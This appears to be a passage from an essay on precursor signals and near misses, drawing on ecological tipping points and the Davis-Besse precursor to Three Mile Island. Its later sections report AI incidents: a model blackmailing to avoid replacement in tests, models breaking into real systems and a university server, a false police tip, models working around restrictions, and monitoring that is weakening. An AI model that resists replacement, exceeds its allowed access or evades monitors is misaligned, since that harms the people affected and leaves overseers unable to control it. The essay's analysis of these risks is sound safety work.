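Precursor signals can also give false alarms. For example, rougher weather makes a lake fluctuate more widely even when it isn't near collapse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 lakes are near collapse, and a test catches 80 percent of those but wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It flags 40 lakes that are near collapse and 95 that aren't, so only about 30 percent of its alarms are right. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) note in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* that researchers often test these signals on systems they chose because they had collapsed. In their simulations, systems that collapsed purely by chance often showed the signals too.

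People can find out how reliable a warning signal is by comparing many similar lakes. Kloor (2009), in *Just Before Collapse*, quotes Scheffer and colleagues as saying that thresholds may be discoverable where transitions happen repeatedly. But there is only one Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used sea temperatures since 1870 as a stand-in for the circulation, found signs of slowing down, and estimated that it would collapse between 2025 and 2095, most likely around the middle of the century. Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) applied the method with other datasets and assumptions and got dates from 2050 to 8065. The circulation may well be losing stability, but these dates are too far apart to be much use for planning.

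None of this carries over directly to AI. Critical slowing down can be detected only in a system that settles back to a resting state after small disturbances, and only with a long record of those recoveries. Successive AI models are not a single system recovering from shocks. Their possible precursors are separate incidents, so nuclear power is a closer comparison.

### The rehearsal for Three Mile Island

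On 24 September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio stuck open, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. A rising water level in one tank, the pressurizer, misled the operators, and they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. After about 20 minutes they closed a second valve and stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and nobody was hurt. Derivan, the shift supervisor that night, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. It began almost exactly like the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania 18 months later, where the leak lasted more than two hours and much of the reactor core was destroyed.

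Several people had understood the warning. Devanney recounts in *A Little Background* that Joe Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote in November 1977 that the company should perhaps tell its customers. A colleague replied that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had come out fine. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who headed work on emergency cooling, sent a stronger memo. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, an internal company memo called it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the same event at full power would have uncovered the core. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an engineer at another utility also spotted the problem, but nobody passed the correct instructions on to the plants.

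The NRC now looks for such events systematically. An outside committee had recommended this in 1978, and the NRC set up its precursor programme in the summer of 1979, after the accident, as the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes. Analysts take an event in which the core survived, list what else would have had to go wrong, and estimate the chance that it would have. In the simplest case,

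chance of core damage = chance of next failure × chance of the one after × ...

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) counts an event as a precursor if its chance of leading to core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if that chance is at least one in a thousand. The Davis-Besse event is rated one in a thousand, the minimum for a significant precursor. Ten more significant precursors occurred between that event and the accident at Three Mile Island, one of them at the Three Mile Island reactor. The worst, at Rancho Seco in California in March 1978, is rated 3 in 10. If these ratings are right and the events were independent, the eleven together had about a 35 percent chance of damaging at least one core.

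The record as a whole was alarming, but the event most like the accident had one of the lowest ratings. The rating reflected the danger to the core, which was probably small that night with the reactor at 9 percent power, rather than how much could be learned from the event.

Counting precursors alone can also mislead, because a few of them can account for most of the risk. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors at US plants from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them account for about 65 percent of the total risk, so on average each of the two contributed about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72.

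This method estimates state risk, meaning how likely accidents are at plants that keep running much as before. It doesn't test for a threshold in the level of activity. It also relies on detailed models of each plant, and nobody has a comparable model of how an AI incident could grow into a catastrophe. Multiplying the probabilities that successive safeguards fail would also be less reliable for AI. When a pump fails in a nuclear plant, nothing then tries to disable the spare, but an AI system that is trying to get past one safeguard may try to get past the next one too.

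### Why a near miss can make people bolder

The colleague who answered Kelly's memo took a near miss as a success. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments on this habit. In one, students, NASA staff and contractors read about a manager who had made poor decisions on an unmanned space mission, such as skipping a review to save time. The decisions were the same for everyone, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into trouble and survived only by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and higher than after the failure.

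In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on in bad weather. Some first learned that the rover had already come through similar weather undamaged. They were more willing to drive on than participants who weren't told this, even though both groups were told the same odds of a wheel failure.

Taking more risk after surviving a danger can be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks each storm has either a 40 percent or a 10 percent chance of wrecking the rover, and considers the two equally likely. After three storms without damage, the probability that the higher figure is right falls from 50 to 23 percent, and the risk from the next storm falls from 25 to 17 percent. But someone who already knows the odds learns nothing about them from the rover's survival. And if the rover survived a storm only because a rock happened to shelter it, that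 storm was evidence of danger.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that a near miss makes people less careful if they see it as a disaster that didn't happen, and more careful if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Davis-Besse could be described either way.

### AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

AI companies and government testers have reported many cases of models doing things they shouldn't. It is hard to tell whether a given incident would be more likely near a threshold, or would happen anyway as companies give more models more tasks and more access.

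In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where someone planned to replace it. The model resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96 percent of scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post, and models from other companies behaved similarly. The testers designed the scenarios to tempt a model, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original tests, which is reassuring only if the models have really changed rather than learned to recognise the tests.

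Some of the 2026 incidents happened outside any simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the exercises were connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The same partner had built all four exercises, so the incidents are far from independent warnings.

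When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, while acknowledging that it was more likely to do real harm. A mistaken belief about being in a simulation would make the break-ins fairly innocent, but it may not fully explain them. Anthropic points out that the models stuck to their exercises and never tried to hide what they had done, and it considers such break-ins unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack.

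Something similar happened when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5 with the internet deliberately switched on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. This figure is more useful than most because the total number of runs is known, so the underlying rate under those conditions can be estimated at about 11 to 35 percent. If testers repeated the exercise safely on each new model, they could see whether the rate was rising.

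Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In the best known, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip saying that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page gave no description. The police found the tip marked as spam.

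Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a more skilful case from the same report. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's website, so it found a script there that would return any file and used it to copy the script's own code. It then found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server.

| Incident | Why it might be likelier near a threshold | Why it might happen anyway |
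|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in tests, 2025 | A model that resists replacement may also resist control | The testers designed the temptation |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's exercises | The model carried on when it had reason to think the harm was real | Instructions to attack, and a connection left open |
| Nine of 43 runs at AISI | The model exceeded its task often, and affected real people | Open internet and no cyber safeguards |
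| False police tip | Hardly at all | A small model filling in forms on random pages |
| Commands on a university server | The model had the skill to get round an obstacle nobody meant it to pass | More agents meeting more obstacles |

The police tip caused the most outrage, but it is the weakest evidence in the table because it took little ability, and Haiku 4.5 was far from Anthropic's strongest model. The university case did take ability, but that may be like the warm water in the well. A stronger model can do more things, including more unwanted things, and developers can already see from tests that it is stronger. The case is evidence that a threshold is near only if this kind of skill is close to what a model would need to escape control. That is plausible, but nobody has shown how close it is.

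Anthropic calls most of the October behaviour "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. This trait deserves more attention than any single incident, because a persistent model becomes more dangerous as its skills grow, even if its persistence doesn't increase. OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, which involved a model the company had underestimated, was evidence about the level already reached and only indirectly about the threshold.

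When more models are in use, an incident is weaker evidence that the threshold is near, and a quiet quarter is stronger evidence that it isn't. In the example with a 20 percent prior, suppose that three times as many models are in use, each with the same chance of an incident as before. The probability of at least one incident in a quarter rises from 0.6 to 0.94 if the threshold is near, and from 0.2 to 0.49 if it isn't. A quarter with an incident now raises the chance that the threshold is near to only 32 percent, instead of 43. A quiet quarter lowers it to 3 percent, instead of 11, because an incident would have been almost certain if the threshold were near.

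It is hard to learn much from a growing list of incidents without knowing how many tasks agents have done and with what access. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, which could be many or few. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that companies' controls often fail, but only weak evidence about how near any threshold is. They still slightly raise the probability that one is near. Ten independent incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise that probability from 20 percent to 61 percent, but these incidents are not independent, and 1.2 would itself be a guess.

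### When nobody reports anything

A quarter with no reported incidents lowers the chance that a threshold is near only if someone would have noticed an incident. The false tip is dated 18 July, but Anthropic didn't find it until 28 September, 72 days later, so the record still showed no incident in August. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and they called the two-month delay unacceptable.

The break-ins took even longer to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. That search missed a fourth from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for outside evaluators. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no others as severe. This is much better evidence than the first search that no others as severe occurred, although it relies on one Claude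 model to recognise what another did.

Outsiders see less than the companies do. Bot Mutiny also reports that Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Google says the model stopped each time.

The next table adds detection to the earlier example. The probabilities of an incident are still 0.6 and 0.2, but people notice only some incidents.

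| Share of incidents people notice | Chance of being near after a noticed incident | Chance after a quarter with none noticed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43% | 11% |
| Half | 43% | 16% |
| One in ten | 43% | 19% |
| One in five if near, four in five if not | 16% | 21% |

In the first three rows, poor detection makes it less reassuring to see no incidents, but an incident that is noticed is as alarming as before. In the last row, incidents are harder to notice near the threshold, perhaps because the models involved are better at avoiding monitors. Seeing an incident is then mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people can still catch the model, and seeing none is slightly more worrying than having no information.

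Recent findings make this last row harder to dismiss. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in AISI's own tests, many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes oversight as especially important because developers can't yet guarantee that models will behave as intended. People also need oversight to find out what happened after an incident.

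AISI's finding means that a year without serious incidents should reassure people less in 2027 than it would have in 2025, unless monitoring improves in the meantime. The finding is not itself evidence that a threshold is near. One way to track how well monitoring works is to plant harmless fake incidents and count how many the monitors catch. That would give a figure for the first column of the table, at least for incidents like the planted ones.

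### What companies must report

New York's RAISE Act will give large AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so even a 72-hour limit would not have shortened the 72 days that passed before Anthropic noticed the false tip.

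The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the reporting deadlines. California's definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Only the last is clearly a precursor, and most of the others are harms that a precursor should warn of. A false tip that hurt nobody fits none of these categories. Anthropic chose to publish its October cases. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, quoted in Bot Mutiny, welcomed this but said it underlined the need for independent verification.

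Nuclear regulators review a much wider range of events. US plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts set aside 141 of them at the first screening, examined the other 24 and found nine precursors, plus a tenth from an inspection. Most of the reports were unimportant, but analysts have to read them to catch events like Davis-Besse before anyone knows that they matter. A similar system for AI would need companies to report failures that did no harm, along with how many tasks their agents had attempted. It would also need analysts who don't work for the company. Companies might resist because reporting more harmless failures than a rival looks bad. A rule that applied to every company would partly solve this.

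### Would a warning shot be enough?

Some people expect a warning shot, an AI accident bad enough to frighten everyone but short of a catastrophe. They think governments and companies would then take the danger seriously, so holding back now is less necessary.

Incidents have sometimes prompted precautions. The NRC started its precursor programme within months of Three Mile Island, although the programme had been recommended the year before. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic has cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet until it is confident that its monitoring catches behaviour like the October cases. But the responses to the 2026 incidents mostly closed the specific gap that had let a model through. Apart from OpenAI's short pause, they didn't slow the growth of capability, which is what would matter if a threshold in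 capability were near.

One reason not to rely on a warning shot is that none may come, as If Anyone Builds It points out. A warning can also look minor when it comes, as at Davis-Besse, or come too late because each step is too large. If wells taste salty only within two metres of the threshold and farmers go down five metres at a time, 60 percent of those who cross it will go straight from fresh water to ruin. A new generation of AI models is also a large step, and a company makes it larger by shortening the time between generations without testing in between.

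The farmers' stopping rule shows how good the warnings would have to be. At ten metres, going one metre deeper was worth $1.2 million and carried an expected loss of $2 million. Let w be the chance that a warning comes in time and that the farmers act on it and escape the loss. The expected loss is then

(1 − w) × h × D

and the extra metre is worth the risk only if w is above 40 percent. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the salt shows early enough, a 70 percent chance that the farmers recognise it if it does, and a 70 percent chance that they then stop in time. Each of these is more likely than not, but together they make w only 34 percent, so the farmers should stay where they are. False alarms would raise the bar further, because every needless halt costs them water.

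People can improve w without knowing where the threshold is, by taking smaller steps, watching more closely and deciding beforehand what would make them stop. Deciding beforehand takes almost no effort and protects against the habit that Dillon and Tinsley found, because it is easier to call an event a warning before it happens than after everyone has come through it unharmed. The NRC's cut-offs of one in a million and one in a thousand work this way, and an event that reaches the higher one goes into a report to Congress whether or not it caused harm.
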